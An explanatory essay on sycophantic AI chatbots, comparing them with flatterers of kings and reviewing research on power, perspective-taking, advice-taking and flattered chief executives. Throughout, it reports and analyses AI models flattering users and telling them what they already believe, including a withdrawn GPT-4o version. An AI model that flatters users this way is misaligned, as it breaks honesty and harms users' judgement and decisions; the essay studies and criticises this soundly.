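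General distrust of chatbots doesn't seem to make people doubt a chatbot's praise. In a June 2026 survey described in *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), 39% of US adults said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the reverse. Adults under 30 were especially sceptical, yet they are also the most likely to get emotional support from chatbots. Someone can think chatbots are bad for lonely people and still believe a chatbot that praises his poem.

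A user also lacks suspicious onlookers. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews evidence that people who receive flattery often fail to examine its motives, because it matches the good opinion they already have of themselves. Observers don't get the pleasure of being flattered and tend to be cynical. Across seven main and six supplementary studies, with 4,612 participants in total, observers often saw leaders who granted favours to flatterers as naive. They also thought these leaders less competent and the organisation less fair.

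A leader who rewards flattery in front of others will look foolish, which gives him a reason to resist it even when he enjoys it. Du and colleagues point out that chatbot conversations rarely have a human audience. A manager who promotes a flatterer has to face the rest of the office, but nobody sees him accept a chatbot's praise for his memo unless he shows them the conversation, which risks at most some embarrassment.

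### One ruler's mistakes and many users' mistakes

A king's decisions bind his country, so if he wrongly believes that he can win a war, soldiers who never heard the flattery die for it. Erasmus, whom Stice quotes, wrote that flatterers had overthrown the most flourishing empires. A user who wrongly believes that his novel will make him rich may quit his job, which can be terrible for him and his family but does little harm to anyone else.

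Some users do have power over many people. Krafton's chief executive consulted ChatGPT about a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and his actions affected the studio's staff. For someone in that position, the chatbot adds to the flattery he already gets from people. Stice suspects that the heads of AI companies hear so much sycophancy themselves that they cannot see it as a problem. She offers no evidence, but if she is right, they are making the same mistake as flattered rulers before them, and it affects everyone who uses their models.

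The larger difference is that a court flatters one king, while the same few models may flatter millions of users on the same day. Those users would not necessarily make similar mistakes, though, because a sycophantic model pushes each user towards what that user already thinks. It can tell two brothers on opposite sides of a quarrel that each is right. A model that favoured one political party would instead push everyone the same way, as state propaganda does.

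When people's opinions differ, the effects of flattering them partly cancel out. Suppose 60% of voters have a mistaken belief about a tax. If they all consult an adviser who always agrees with them, 60% will still be mistaken afterwards, though perhaps more firmly. A candid adviser who corrected 30% of the mistaken voters and misled 5% of the others would reduce the mistaken share to 44%. Flattery therefore preserves a mistaken majority that already existed and that candid advice would have removed. If 60% had been right at the start, flattery would have preserved a correct majority.

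Flattering many people is most dangerous when they already share a mistake. If thousands of small investors are excited about the same stock, a chatbot that encourages each of them separately can strengthen a bubble without recommending the stock. A court flatterer spoke to too few people to have this effect.

Mistakes are also easier to correct when they share a source. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days, which changed the answers for every ChatGPT user who had been using it. A country with a thousand flattered nobles would have had to reform each household separately. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what users have already done because of its answers, such as quitting a job.

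### Humility in a democracy

Clark, a critic of AI flattery, argues that it erodes the humility that democratic citizens need. This shifts the worry from individual mistakes to how people govern themselves. Citizens have to listen to people they disagree with and give way when outvoted. Both are easier if they think they might be wrong, and they are more likely to think so if other people sometimes tell them they are. An AI that they use constantly and that rarely contradicts them could weaken that humility.

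In a democracy, citizens together do part of a king's job, since they choose who governs and, in a referendum, what the law will be. Each has a tiny share of the power, but if flattery makes most of them a little more stubborn, the public as a whole may behave more like a ruler spoiled by flattery. This is the best argument that ordinary people's vanity now matters as much as a ruler's did, and it doesn't require any one user to resemble a king.

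It is harder to show that chatbots have this effect. In Pew's survey, only 13% of US adults said they used chatbots to get news, so most people still get their political information elsewhere. That figure may understate the problem, because people also learn humility outside politics. Someone who has never had to admit that he was wrong about his flatmate may find it harder to admit that he was wrong about immigration. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers about personal conflicts made people more convinced they were right. But this is weak evidence that such answers change a person's general attitude, and even weaker evidence that they change how he treats political opponents.

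Citizens of a democracy also meet disagreement that no chatbot can prevent. Their party loses elections, their neighbours put up signs for the other side, and their relatives argue with them at dinner. A voter hears opponents during almost any election campaign, whereas Ceauşescu could go for years without hearing one. Some people come away from these experiences angrier and just as sure of themselves, but they still find it hard to believe that everyone agrees with them.

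Politicians and partisan newspapers were flattering citizens long before chatbots, telling voters that they were wise and readers that they were right. Mishra (2024), in *AI's Honey Trap*, argues that social media had already fractured what people read and hear, and that AI systems designed to agree with us will make genuine disagreement even harder to find. Whether they do depends on what they replace. A man who asks a chatbot about a new law instead of watching a channel that flatters his party may hear more of the other side, even if the model favors his views. But if he asks it instead of talking to a relative who would have told him he was wrong, he loses that disagreement.

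## Does power make people worse at taking others' perspectives?

Flattery may explain why a king could not imagine how a tax looked to the people paying it, but power could have had the same effect without flattery. Psychologists have tested whether power alone makes people worse at perspective-taking, though many of their subjects were students who held no power over anyone.

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) gives two reasons to expect power to make people worse at taking others' perspectives. First, people with power depend less on others. A clerk who wants Friday off has to judge his manager's mood before he asks, while a manager who wants him to work on Saturday can just tell him. Second, people with power have more demands on their attention. A manager with forty clerks cannot give each of them as much thought as they give her.

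### The 2006 experiments

Galinsky and colleagues used power priming, in which students write about a time when they had power over someone or, in the low-power group, a time when someone had power over them. The technique relies on the assumption that the memory revives the feelings and habits of thought that go with power, even though the students aren't given control over anyone or anything.

The method does not fit the two reasons very well. Writing the essay does not make a student less dependent on other people or give the student more people to keep track of. The experiment can work only if having power teaches people to overlook others' perspectives and remembering power is enough to bring the habit back.

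In one experiment, 57 students drew a capital E on their own foreheads. In the high-power group, 33% drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% in the low-power group. Those percentages fit 8 people out of 24 and 4 out of 33, so the finding depends on how about a dozen people drew the letter.

Another 42 students read about a bad dinner at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew that this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. They rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend, and the high-power group gave an average of 3.74, against 4.84 in the low-power group. Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual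 scores:

d = (4.84 − 3.74) / 1.43 = 0.77

The average student who had written about having power expected the message to seem less sincere than about 78% of the low-power group did (d = 0.77). Students in the high-power group were more likely to assume that the friend knew what they themselves knew.

In the last experiment, 70 students took a standard test of recognising emotions in faces. Those who had written about having power made 4.54 errors on average, and a control group made 3.11. The control group is useful because the other two experiments compared only high-power and low-power groups. Their results could have occurred because feeling powerless makes people more attentive, rather than because feeling powerful makes them less attentive.

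The tasks measure different things. Drawing the letter shows which viewpoint people adopt without being prompted, and anyone who drew it facing themselves could have turned it round if asked. The message task requires people to set aside something they know. Recognising an angry face may involve no perspective-taking, since you can see that a man is angry without knowing why.

### Larger replications

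Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the message task with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. They first asked the original researchers for materials and advice. The high-power group rated the message's apparent sincerity at 3.75 and the low-power group at 3.80, a difference of d = 0.03 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.10). Even at the top of that interval, the average high-power participant would give a lower rating than only 54% of the low-power group.

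The high-power averages in the two studies are almost identical, at 3.74 and 3.75, but the low-power group averaged 4.84 in 2006 and 3.80 in the replication. If the original low-power group had about 21 students, it may by chance have contained people who were unusually good at this task. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different people years apart.

Small studies are prone to this kind of error. With 21 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if d is at least 0.62. If the true effect were 0.10, a study of that size could detect it only when chance inflated it more than sixfold.

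A defender of the original finding could argue that the priming was weaker in the replication, because participants did a series of unrelated tasks in random order in one session and may not have thought much about an essay on power. But they were paying some attention, because they showed a strong Stroop effect (people are slower to name the colour of a word when the word names a different colour). Ebersole and colleagues also checked whether the priming worked better on people who had written more, and found no reliable difference.

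FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records only this attempt, which it lists as failed, but there was at least one other. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, a 2017 conference poster, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk repeated the letter task in person and adapted it for American and British participants online. Only the results from the online Americans leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no difference between the groups.

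The 2006 percentages give an odds ratio of 3.6, or 0.28 with the groups reversed, and both are well outside that interval. The poster's title calls the evidence mixed, which is fair because the interval leaves room for a modest effect. At the end of the interval most favourable to the original finding, feeling powerful would raise the share of self-facing letters from 12% to about 20%, compared with 33% in the 2006 study.

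### What does power priming do?

These failures could mean that power has little effect on perspective-taking, or that writing an essay is a poor way to study power. In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) argue against the essay method, which is a form of priming. They cite a review of 399 experiments on the consequences of power, in which 54% of the manipulations used priming. Power usually means control over resources that others want, and priming gives people only the feeling of it. Priming also has to mention power, so participants may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect.

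Khademi and colleagues measured the problem by giving some participants a little real power: each divided five lottery tickets among five strangers and could keep none. In pre-tests, this made people feel at least as powerful as writing the essay did. In the main experiment, with about 1,600 people, 39% of those who wrote essays later picked out the hypothesis that power increases risk-taking, compared with 20% in the lottery version. Asking people beforehand how powerful they felt also made the purpose easier to guess. Of those who wrote an essay and were asked that question, 46% identified the hypothesis, compared with 7% of those who did neither.

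Power made participants describe themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but it had no detectable effect on their choices when real money was at stake. People can easily say what they think a powerful person would say, but they may lose money if they act on it.

This criticism applies less to the letter task than to most power experiments. A student who guessed that the researchers were interested in power would still have had to work out how drawing an E on her forehead related to it. The purpose of a questionnaire about empathy is much easier to guess.

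*The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (Guo and Yun, 2026) used such a questionnaire with 146 students in China. The students wrote about having or lacking power, reported how powerful they felt, and then rated statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions". The high-power group reported much less empathy (d = 1.45, nearly twice the effect in the 2006 message task), but the groups differed much less in how powerful they felt (d = 0.55).

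The essay changed people's empathy more than twice as much as their sense of power, which is odd if it reduces empathy by making them feel powerful. Perhaps remembering being controlled by someone makes people more empathetic for some reason other than feeling less powerful. Or perhaps some students guessed the study's purpose, since they had just answered the kind of question that helped Khademi's participants guess it. Either way, feeling sensitive to other people's emotions is different from judging those emotions correctly.

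Experimenters can also influence results unintentionally. Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes five experiments by Thandiwe Gilder and Erin Heerey. In four of them, the experimenters thought they knew which participants had received a high-power prime, but a computer had switched the prime half the time. Participants' behaviour depended more on what the experimenter believed than on the prime they had received. None of the tasks measured perspective-taking. The finding is relevant to the 2006 results only if that year's experimenters knew which group each participant was in. In the large replication, a computer presented the message task, which left less room for such influence.

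Galinsky and his colleagues defend the method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017), where they argue that the effect depends on how easily people recall the episode. This is plausible, because a student who struggles to recall a time when she had power may finish the essay feeling less powerful than when she started. But this would explain the failed replication of the message task only if a great many participants had struggled.

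Other claims about power priming have also weakened. Researchers once reported that people who felt powerful played golf and darts better. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found that power may have little or no effect on such skills.

### Evidence that power helps

Some experiments have found that power makes people better at reading others. *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity* (Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall, 2009) reports four studies with between 76 and 157 participants each. The researchers put participants in high-power or low-power positions, primed them with words or memories, or told them to adopt a style of leadership, then tested how accurately the participants judged other people. High power consistently led to more accurate judgements than low power.

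In one of these studies, 96 people recalled having power, lacking it, or neither, and took the same emotion-recognition test that Galinsky and colleagues had used. Recalling power improved performance. The two studies used nearly identical procedures and found opposite results, but each had fewer than a hundred people, and neither is a strong basis for a conclusion about rulers.

Schmid Mast and colleagues found that feeling respected and proud partly explained the improvement. Flattery produces the same feelings, so they may harm a ruler's judgement of other people less than the old writers feared.

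*How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2013) lists 16 results on power and reading other people. Power made people worse at it in six, made them better in five, and made no significant difference in the other five. Three of the six harmful effects come from the 2006 experiments, and three of the five beneficial ones come from Schmid Mast's 2009 paper, so much of the apparent disagreement is between two research teams.

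Bombari and colleagues suggest that the tasks require different skills. Working out what someone knows takes deliberate reasoning, while recognising a facial expression may depend more on automatically imitating it internally. Power might impair the reasoning but leave the imitation intact or even improve it. This could explain why the letter task and the 2009 results point in different directions, but not why the same test of emotions gave opposite results. They suggest this happened because some people concentrate on the situation when recalling power and others on how it felt, though nobody had tested this idea when they proposed it.

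They also cite an early version of a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies and found that people with more power judged others slightly more accurately. The average correlation was 0.07, so power accounted for about half of one per cent of the differences in accuracy between people. The results varied enormously from study to study, so the average may hide real benefits in some situations and real harm in others.

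In the published version of the analysis, people whom experimenters had placed in a higher position remembered other people's words better, but in live conversations they were worse at inferring what others' behaviour meant. The second result is doubtful because of flaws in the methods. People with dominant personalities were neither better nor worse at reading others overall, but those whose dominance was empathic and responsible were more accurate, and those whose dominance was egoistic and aggressive were less accurate.

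### Does it depend on the person?

Several studies suggest that power strengthens whatever concern for others a person already has. Schmid Mast and colleagues found that powerful people who led empathically judged others more accurately than those who led egoistically. Fatovic's *448 Power and Perspective-Taking* summarises an experiment in which 100 students recalled having more or less power than their roommates. Power could increase the students' perspective-taking, depending on their self-esteem.

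The same pattern appears among couples. In an experiment at Berkeley, 70 students in relationships wrote either about having a lot of power over their partner or about their partner having a lot over them. They then reported how much they tried to see things from their partner's side. On average, it made no difference which essay they wrote. But the effect of power was more negative among students who felt less grateful to their partners, a group the researchers regarded as more self-focused.

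This experiment's evidence is weaker than it sounds. Neither the harm among less grateful students nor the benefit among more grateful ones was statistically significant, though the difference between the two effects was. The students also rated their gratitude after writing the essay, which might have changed how grateful they felt. Later studies by the same researchers avoided that problem by measuring people's focus on themselves beforehand. In one, couples discussed something they disagreed on, with one partner put in charge of the conversation. Being in charge made more self-focused people worse at judging their partner's thoughts and feelings.

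If power works this way, its effect on a ruler depends on what he was like before he got it. Erasmus's hope of educating a prince before he takes the throne would then make sense. It would also mean that a country that gives power to whoever fights hardest for it may choose the people whom power harms most.

### Knowing and caring

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, is the largest recent review of research on power, and it supports a different account of how powerful people behave. According to this theory, from 2003, power turns people's attention towards rewards, makes their thinking more automatic, improves their mood and loosens their restraint, while a lack of power makes them watchful and cautious. Across 813 samples and 269,534 participants, feelings explained more of power's effect on behaviour than attention or thinking did.

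Perspective-taking is not one of the outcomes in this theory. More automatic thinking might reduce it, since setting aside what you know takes effort, but that is a guess that the meta-analysis did not test. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and sexually harass people. Sabey compares power to caffeine, which heightens whatever was already there.

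Loosened restraint can look like a failure of perspective-taking. A manager who interrupts a clerk may know that the clerk minds, and a king who taxes a starving province may know how his subjects feel. If so, they lack a reason to hold back, and that needs a different remedy from a failure to understand. Telling the king how hungry the peasants are will help only if he did not know or had not thought about it.

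### Holding power and feeling it

Research on people who hold positions of power is closer to the ruler's case, but the positions often last only as long as the experiment. In a common design, two strangers work together as boss and subordinate, and each then guesses what the other felt. The researchers compare each guess with what the other person reported feeling.

A boss can do well on this test without noticing anything about her partner. If most subordinates find the task boring but like their boss, she can guess the same of hers and usually be right. Psychologists call this stereotype accuracy. Kenny and colleagues (2010) reanalysed earlier data to remove its effect, and found that subordinates generally perceived their bosses more accurately than the bosses perceived them. This is some of the best evidence for the dependence explanation, because a subordinate has more reason to study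 the person in charge.

When a boss misreads her subordinate, it is also hard to tell whether she is bad at reading people or the subordinate is hard to read. In one role-playing study that Bombari and colleagues include, people with more power were worse at reading their subordinates because the subordinates sent more ambiguous signals. A king surrounded by frightened officials would have had the same difficulty even if power had not made him worse at reading people.

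Real power may also have effects that the feeling of power lacks. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combined 245 samples from 154 studies of how power affects bold and cautious behaviour. Wei and Jiao report that holding power made people feel powerful, which made them bolder and less cautious, but that holding power also directly made them more cautious. A new manager may feel free to do as she likes and still hesitate because her staff could lose their jobs if she makes a mistake, a worry that someone who has only written an essay about power doesn't have.

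Social status also differs from power, because people can respect someone who has no power over them. In the published meta-analysis, people of higher socioeconomic status did better on standard tests of reading others, which counts against a simple rule that people at the top understand others less.

### From students to kings

Little evidence supports the claim that a brief feeling of power makes people worse at perspective-taking. The effect failed to replicate on the message task in a sample seventy times as large as the original, it shrank or disappeared on the letter task, and the emotion test has produced opposite results. A small effect could still exist, perhaps mainly in self-centred people, but the evidence is too weak to explain a tyrant's behaviour by it.

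The claim that holding real power has this effect is more plausible but unsettled. Both reasons given by Galinsky and colleagues apply to people who actually hold power, and Kenny's reanalysis fits the dependence explanation. The 2009 experiments and the wide variation between people count against the claim. Even the strongest of these studies mostly involve strangers who play roles for an hour and know they will soon be equals again.

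Almost none of this research tests whether long rule damages perspective-taking. A student experiment can show whether one proposed cause works on its own, because researchers assign power at random. If a short essay task had reliably made people worse at seeing others' viewpoints, it would have been reasonable to suspect that ruling for years has a larger effect of the same kind. It did not, but that doesn't show that thirty years of being obeyed and deferred to would have no effect.

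The missing evidence is hard to get from historical rulers. A man who seized a throne may have cared little about other people's views before he had power, and his ruthlessness may be how he got it. A king who inherited his throne usually grew up among people who deferred to him, so he can't be compared with himself before he was treated that way. A better test would follow officials or managers from before their promotion until years afterwards, alongside similar people who just missed promotion, and measure how well both groups understood others.

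The dependence explanation may also fit kings less well than it fits office managers. A manager rarely needs to fear her clerks, but a king whose generals might overthrow him has a strong reason to study what they want. Tiberius, who muttered that his senators were ready to be slaves, seems to have understood their motives very well despite his power, though he may have had no idea how his rule looked to a farmer in Gaul.

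## Is it power, praise or filtered information that harms a ruler's judgement?

The experiments on perspective-taking made students feel powerful, but nobody flattered them. Even if every result had held up, they would have shown the effects of power, whereas a chatbot gives its users praise. An argument from spoiled kings to spoiled chatbot users works only if praise, or the one-sided information that came with it, harmed the kings' judgement.

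The history of rulers cannot settle this question. For more than twenty years Ceauşescu controlled his officials, heard them praise him and relied on the reports they wrote. Any of these could explain why he misjudged the crowd below his balcony. To separate their effects, we need cases in which people had only one of the three, or in which one varied while the others stayed much the same. Studies of students and company bosses provide a few such cases.

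### Power and advice

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested whether power makes people ignore advice that is honest and free. In their experiments, a person estimates a quantity, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise her own. The researchers measure how far she moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

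If someone first guesses that a university charges $30,000, hears an adviser say $40,000 and settles on $32,000, she has moved a fifth of the way toward the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.2. When two people are equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 usually works best because averaging their guesses cancels some of their errors, but most people give advice much less weight than that.

In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three photographed jars. Each then wrote about having power, lacking power or what they had eaten recently, and saw another person's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar. Those who wrote about having power moved their estimates 19% of the way towards the other person's, compared with 28% for those who wrote about lacking it and 26% for those who wrote about food. The group that wrote about having power was also more confident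 in its first estimates, which were no more accurate than the other groups'.

Differences in how much people said they considered others' viewpoints did not explain the result. So power could make a ruler a worse listener even if he still considered others' viewpoints as much as before.

Another experiment used real advice of varying quality. See and colleagues had 126 students estimate tuition fees at seven universities and then revise their answers after seeing another student's estimates. Students who had recalled having power moved 19% of the way towards the other student's estimates, compared with 25% for the low-power group. Their final errors averaged $10,015, against $8,748, but a gap that size could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when the researchers compared each group's errors with those it would have made by always averaging its own estimates with the advice. The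 high-power group's errors were $1,542 larger than that benchmark, and the low-power group's were $498 larger. Since the groups differed by only six percentage points in how far they moved, this threefold gap is probably partly due to chance.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, used similar essays in an experiment with coin jars, where 132 students could earn a dollar for each accurate estimate. Students who recalled having power moved 14% of the way towards the advice, while those who recalled lacking it moved 63%. That gap is more than five times the one See and colleagues found with the same kind of task.

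Tost and colleagues also varied the adviser's skill. In an experiment with 199 students, they told some that their adviser had been among the top 5% of performers in an earlier session, and others that theirs had been average. Students who recalled lacking power completely ignored the average adviser on 31% of their estimates and the expert on only 7%. Students who recalled having power completely ignored their adviser on more than half of their estimates, whichever adviser they had.

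The researchers think that people who feel powerful see experts as a threat. They draw on a theory in which having power over someone means that he depends on you. On this view, a king who needs his minister's knowledge has lost some power to the minister, and he can deny the loss by deciding that the minister knows nothing special. In line with this, students who felt powerful reported feeling more competitive than the others when their adviser was an expert, but not when he was average. In another experiment, making powerful people feel cooperative towards their advisers led them to give more weight to experts' advice than to novices'.

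Independent checks on this paper are particularly useful because Francesca Gino co-wrote it, and the data in some of her work has come into question. Her co-authors responded by setting up Many Co-Authors, a website where they declare where the data in their joint papers came from. The site covers 138 papers, so a paper's inclusion is not evidence against it. See and colleagues' experiments provide a partial check, since Gino was not a co-author. They support the direction of the effect but suggest that it is much smaller.

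Both teams used the essay method, so participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. This is less likely to explain the coin-jar result, because the students would have lost money by playing along. But all of these experiments were much smaller than the replication that found no effect of power on the message task.

See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time work, and asked their co-workers how well they took advice. People who reported more power at work took slightly less advice, but the correlation was only −0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. It became significant when the researchers adjusted for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the co-workers thought the person was. Adjusting for leadership ratings makes sense, because people give colleagues they admire high ratings on everything.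 But it may also distort the result, since co-workers could admire someone partly for taking advice.

A ruler may also listen carefully because he thinks his position requires it. In *The Experience versus the Expectations of Power*, Rucker, Hu and Galinsky (2014) asked 90 people how carefully the powerful and the powerless handle information. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated the powerful 5.07 and the powerless 3.82. Rucker and colleagues argue that people become less careful when they focus on how power feels, and more careful when they focus on what others expect of the powerful. Writing about a moment of power probably brings back the feeling more than the duties, so the essay experiments may exaggerate how badly a conscientious king would listen.

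### Is being praised more like having power or having respect?

People often have power and status, meaning the respect of others, together, but they can have either alone. A tax inspector can ruin a shopkeeper who despises him, and a retired judge may have everyone's respect but no control over anyone. A courtier who praises the king is telling him that he has status.

In *Looking Out From the Top*, Blader, Shirako and Chen (2016) report five studies, using various tests, in which status and power affected perspective-taking differently. They had predicted that status would improve it, whereas most earlier research had found that power reduces it. That research included the 2006 experiments, which have since replicated poorly, so the contrast with power is now less secure than the paper suggests.

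Blader and Chen had already found a similar split in how fairly people treat others. People who saw themselves as having more power were less fair, while those who saw themselves as having more status were fairer, according to a New York University summary, *Study reveals those with perception of power or status act differently* (2012).

One possible reason is that people can withdraw their respect. The retired judge will lose her standing if she is rude to her neighbours, so she has a reason to notice what they think. The tax inspector has less reason to, because he keeps his power whatever the shopkeeper thinks of him.

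Other evidence on status points the opposite way. PsyPost's *Individuals perceiving their social status as higher tend to be worse at perceiving emotions of others* describes a study in which people who placed themselves higher in society were worse at judging emotions from pictures. People who thought they had risen during their lives also tended to do worse, though this evidence was preliminary. These are correlations, and placing yourself high in society is different from having the respect of people you know. Someone may rank himself highly because he is rich or misreads what others think of him.

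The research on status does not support the simple view that feeling admired makes people inattentive to others. Feeling admired may even make them more considerate, if they want to stay admired. But a king who believes he deserves all the admiration he gets, and will keep it whatever he does, has no such reason to consider others.

### Flattered chief executives

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011), a study of 451 chief executives of American public companies, provides the best evidence on flattery of real leaders. All of the executives had a great deal of power, so the study mostly compares powerful people who received more flattery with those who received less.

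The researchers surveyed the chief executives in January 2001, along with 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with them. They asked the managers and directors how often in the past year they had slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight when praising it, or stressed their agreement with him when they did not fully agree. On average, each had exaggerated a compliment about strategy 3.6 times and overstated agreement 3.3 times.

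Most of these flatterers worked for other companies, but they still had something to gain, because a well-connected chief executive can recommend people for board seats. Chief executives with higher status received more flattery, especially from people below them in status, as Plutarch would have expected.

Park et al. measured overconfidence by asking the chief executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership, then subtracting the confidential ratings given by the executives' colleagues. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.24. An executive who received one standard deviation more flattery than average would typically be about a quarter of a standard deviation more overconfident.

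The amount of flattery chief executives received had almost no relation to what colleagues actually thought of their judgement (a correlation of −0.03), so the compliments were worthless as evidence of good judgement. The link between flattery and overconfidence therefore came from the chief executives' ratings of their own judgement, which were higher among those who were flattered more.

The researchers then tracked each company's strategy over the next two years through changes in its advertising, research, equipment, overheads, debt and range of businesses. When a company did worse than its competitors, overconfident chief executives were less likely to change its strategy, and companies that changed less went on to perform worse. Among companies that were doing badly, one standard deviation more flattery eventually raised the chief executive's chance of dismissal by an estimated 64%,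 for example from 10% to about 16%. This estimate depends on a chain from flattery through overconfidence, unchanged strategy and poor results to dismissal, so a mistake at any link would alter it.

Flattered chief executives might have stuck to failing strategies because nobody told them the strategies were failing. To check this, Park et al. asked how often colleagues had given chief executives good, bad and neutral information about performance, competitors and the company's standing with others. Chief executives who received more flattery did not hear less bad news. The effect of flattery also remained after controlling for how often they received each kind of information, which suggests that praise can do harm even when information gets through.

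Praise and filtered information are harder to separate than they look. In an interview for the study, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. Industry conditions had been improving at the same time and might have been the main reason for the recovery, "but I didn't mention that". By leaving this out, the manager filtered information as well as giving praise. The survey was designed to count such half-truths as flattery, and a count of bad news cannot show whether colleagues left out the worst of it.

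The study also cannot prove that flattery caused the overconfidence, because the flattery was not randomly assigned. An arrogant person may attract compliments because colleagues can see that he likes them. Park and colleagues found much the same results when they adjusted for narcissism, for a need for deference and, among 313 chief executives, for overconfidence a year earlier, but some other trait could still cause both the flattery and the overconfidence.

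The measurements raise a further doubt, because the chief executives' counts of compliments agreed very closely with their colleagues' counts of *exaggerated* compliments. Such close agreement is surprising when both sides had to remember the compliments over a year, and taken literally it means that hardly any were sincere.

Praise from journalists may matter too. *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of the management researcher Mathew Hayward, describes a study of 106 large acquisitions in which Hayward and Donald Hambrick counted favourable press articles about the buying companies' chief executives. Those who received more praise paid higher premiums over the market price, and shareholders of the buying companies lost more when the premiums were higher. The link between signs of hubris such as this praise and the premium was stronger where the chief executive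 also chaired the board, or where many board members came from inside the company.

Journalists tend to praise people whose companies have done well, and those companies can afford to overpay. Praise may also change what chief executives do without changing what they believe about themselves. An executive who buys a rival to live up to favourable coverage may be anxious rather than overconfident. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2015), a later study of celebrity chief executives, calls fame a double-edged sword and warns newly famous executives about the pressures it brings.

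Park and colleagues found that press praise was also linked to reluctance to change a failing strategy, but the link disappeared once they accounted for flattery from the chief executives' own colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect other managers' opinions more than journalists'. If so, the effect of praise depends heavily on whether the recipient considers its source a good judge.

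### True reports and a false picture

Filtered information can mislead a ruler even when every report is true. Suppose a kingdom has ten provinces, of which eight have a good harvest in a good year and only four in a bad year. The king at first thinks good and bad years are equally likely. His minister tells him about four provinces, all of which had good harvests.

If the minister had picked the provinces at random, this would be strong evidence. All four would be good one time in three in a good year, but only one time in 210 in a bad one. The likelihood ratio would be 70, so the king should be 99% sure that the year is good.

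But a minister who wants to please can find four good provinces in any year. The king would hear the same report whether the year was good or bad, so it should leave his estimate at 50%. Every statement he heard was true, and his arithmetic was correct. His only mistake was to assume the provinces were a random sample, and nothing in the report would have shown him otherwise.

A little suspicion would have helped the king a great deal. If he had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of the minister choosing only good provinces, the same report would have raised his confidence to 79% instead of 99%. If he had put that chance at 50%, his confidence would have reached only 57%. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user goes wrong for a similar reason.

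This kind of error also differs from the others in that supplying the missing facts corrects it. If the king learns that the other six provinces have failed, he will immediately see that the year is bad. A king spoiled by praise may hear the same news and blame lazy governors rather than his own farming policy. A king who discounts advice because he feels powerful may hardly change his estimate. If a ruler keeps making the same mistake after he has seen all the facts, filtered information cannot be the whole explanation.

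At a real court, the causes also reinforce one another. For example, a ruler who grows confident from praise asks fewer questions, so he is less likely to find out about the other six provinces. Removing one cause would therefore weaken the others, but not necessarily remove them.

### What each cause predicts for AI users

Sycophantic AI gives users praise and one-sided information, but it doesn't give them power over other people. If that power was the main thing that harmed rulers' judgement, their history gives chatbot users little reason to worry. Some users may feel powerful because an assistant does whatever they ask, but that would be different from controlling people who have wishes of their own.

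If praise is what harms a ruler's judgement, a chatbot's praise should lead users to overrate their own judgement and, above all, to stick to failing plans. A study that questions people just after a conversation could miss this, because the effect on chief executives was strongest when their companies were already in trouble. A better study might follow people who had started a small business and record who changed course when sales fell. The harm should also be greater among users who see the chatbot as an expert than among those who see it as a machine that says nice things.

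The research on status complicates this prediction. Praise from people might make someone more considerate because he could lose their respect. A user who receives the same praise however he behaves has no such incentive. The praise might make him more confident without making him more attentive to others, though none of these studies tested praise that people received regardless of their behavior.

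If filtered information causes the harm, a modest user should be nearly as vulnerable as a vain one. A cold, one-sided answer about a quarrel should mislead a user as much as a warm one, and she should correct herself when she hears what the answer left out. Researchers can test this far more easily with chatbots than with courtiers. They can instruct one chatbot to praise the user while presenting both sides, and another to present only the user's side without praise, then compare the results.

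Galinsky and colleagues' dependence explanation might still apply to AI users, because they may come to need other people less. A woman who used to go to her sister for comfort and to a colleague for help with contracts might now take both problems to a chatbot. She depends less on both people, though she has gained no control over either, and she may have less reason to notice when her sister is upset.

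The research on power supports this hypothesis only indirectly. The finding that subordinates read their bosses better than their bosses read them fits it, but people who work under someone differ in many ways from people who have stopped asking a sister for advice. The sisters may also still see each other just as often, and get on better once one of them complains less.

A good test would last for months. Researchers would randomly assign participants to a sycophantic assistant, a candid one or none, and record how often they turned to particular friends and relatives for help. At intervals, participants would also guess what those friends and relatives were thinking and feeling, and researchers would compare the guesses with what the friends and relatives reported. The results would support the hypothesis if participants first relied less on someone and then became worse at reading that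 person, but no worse at reading strangers.

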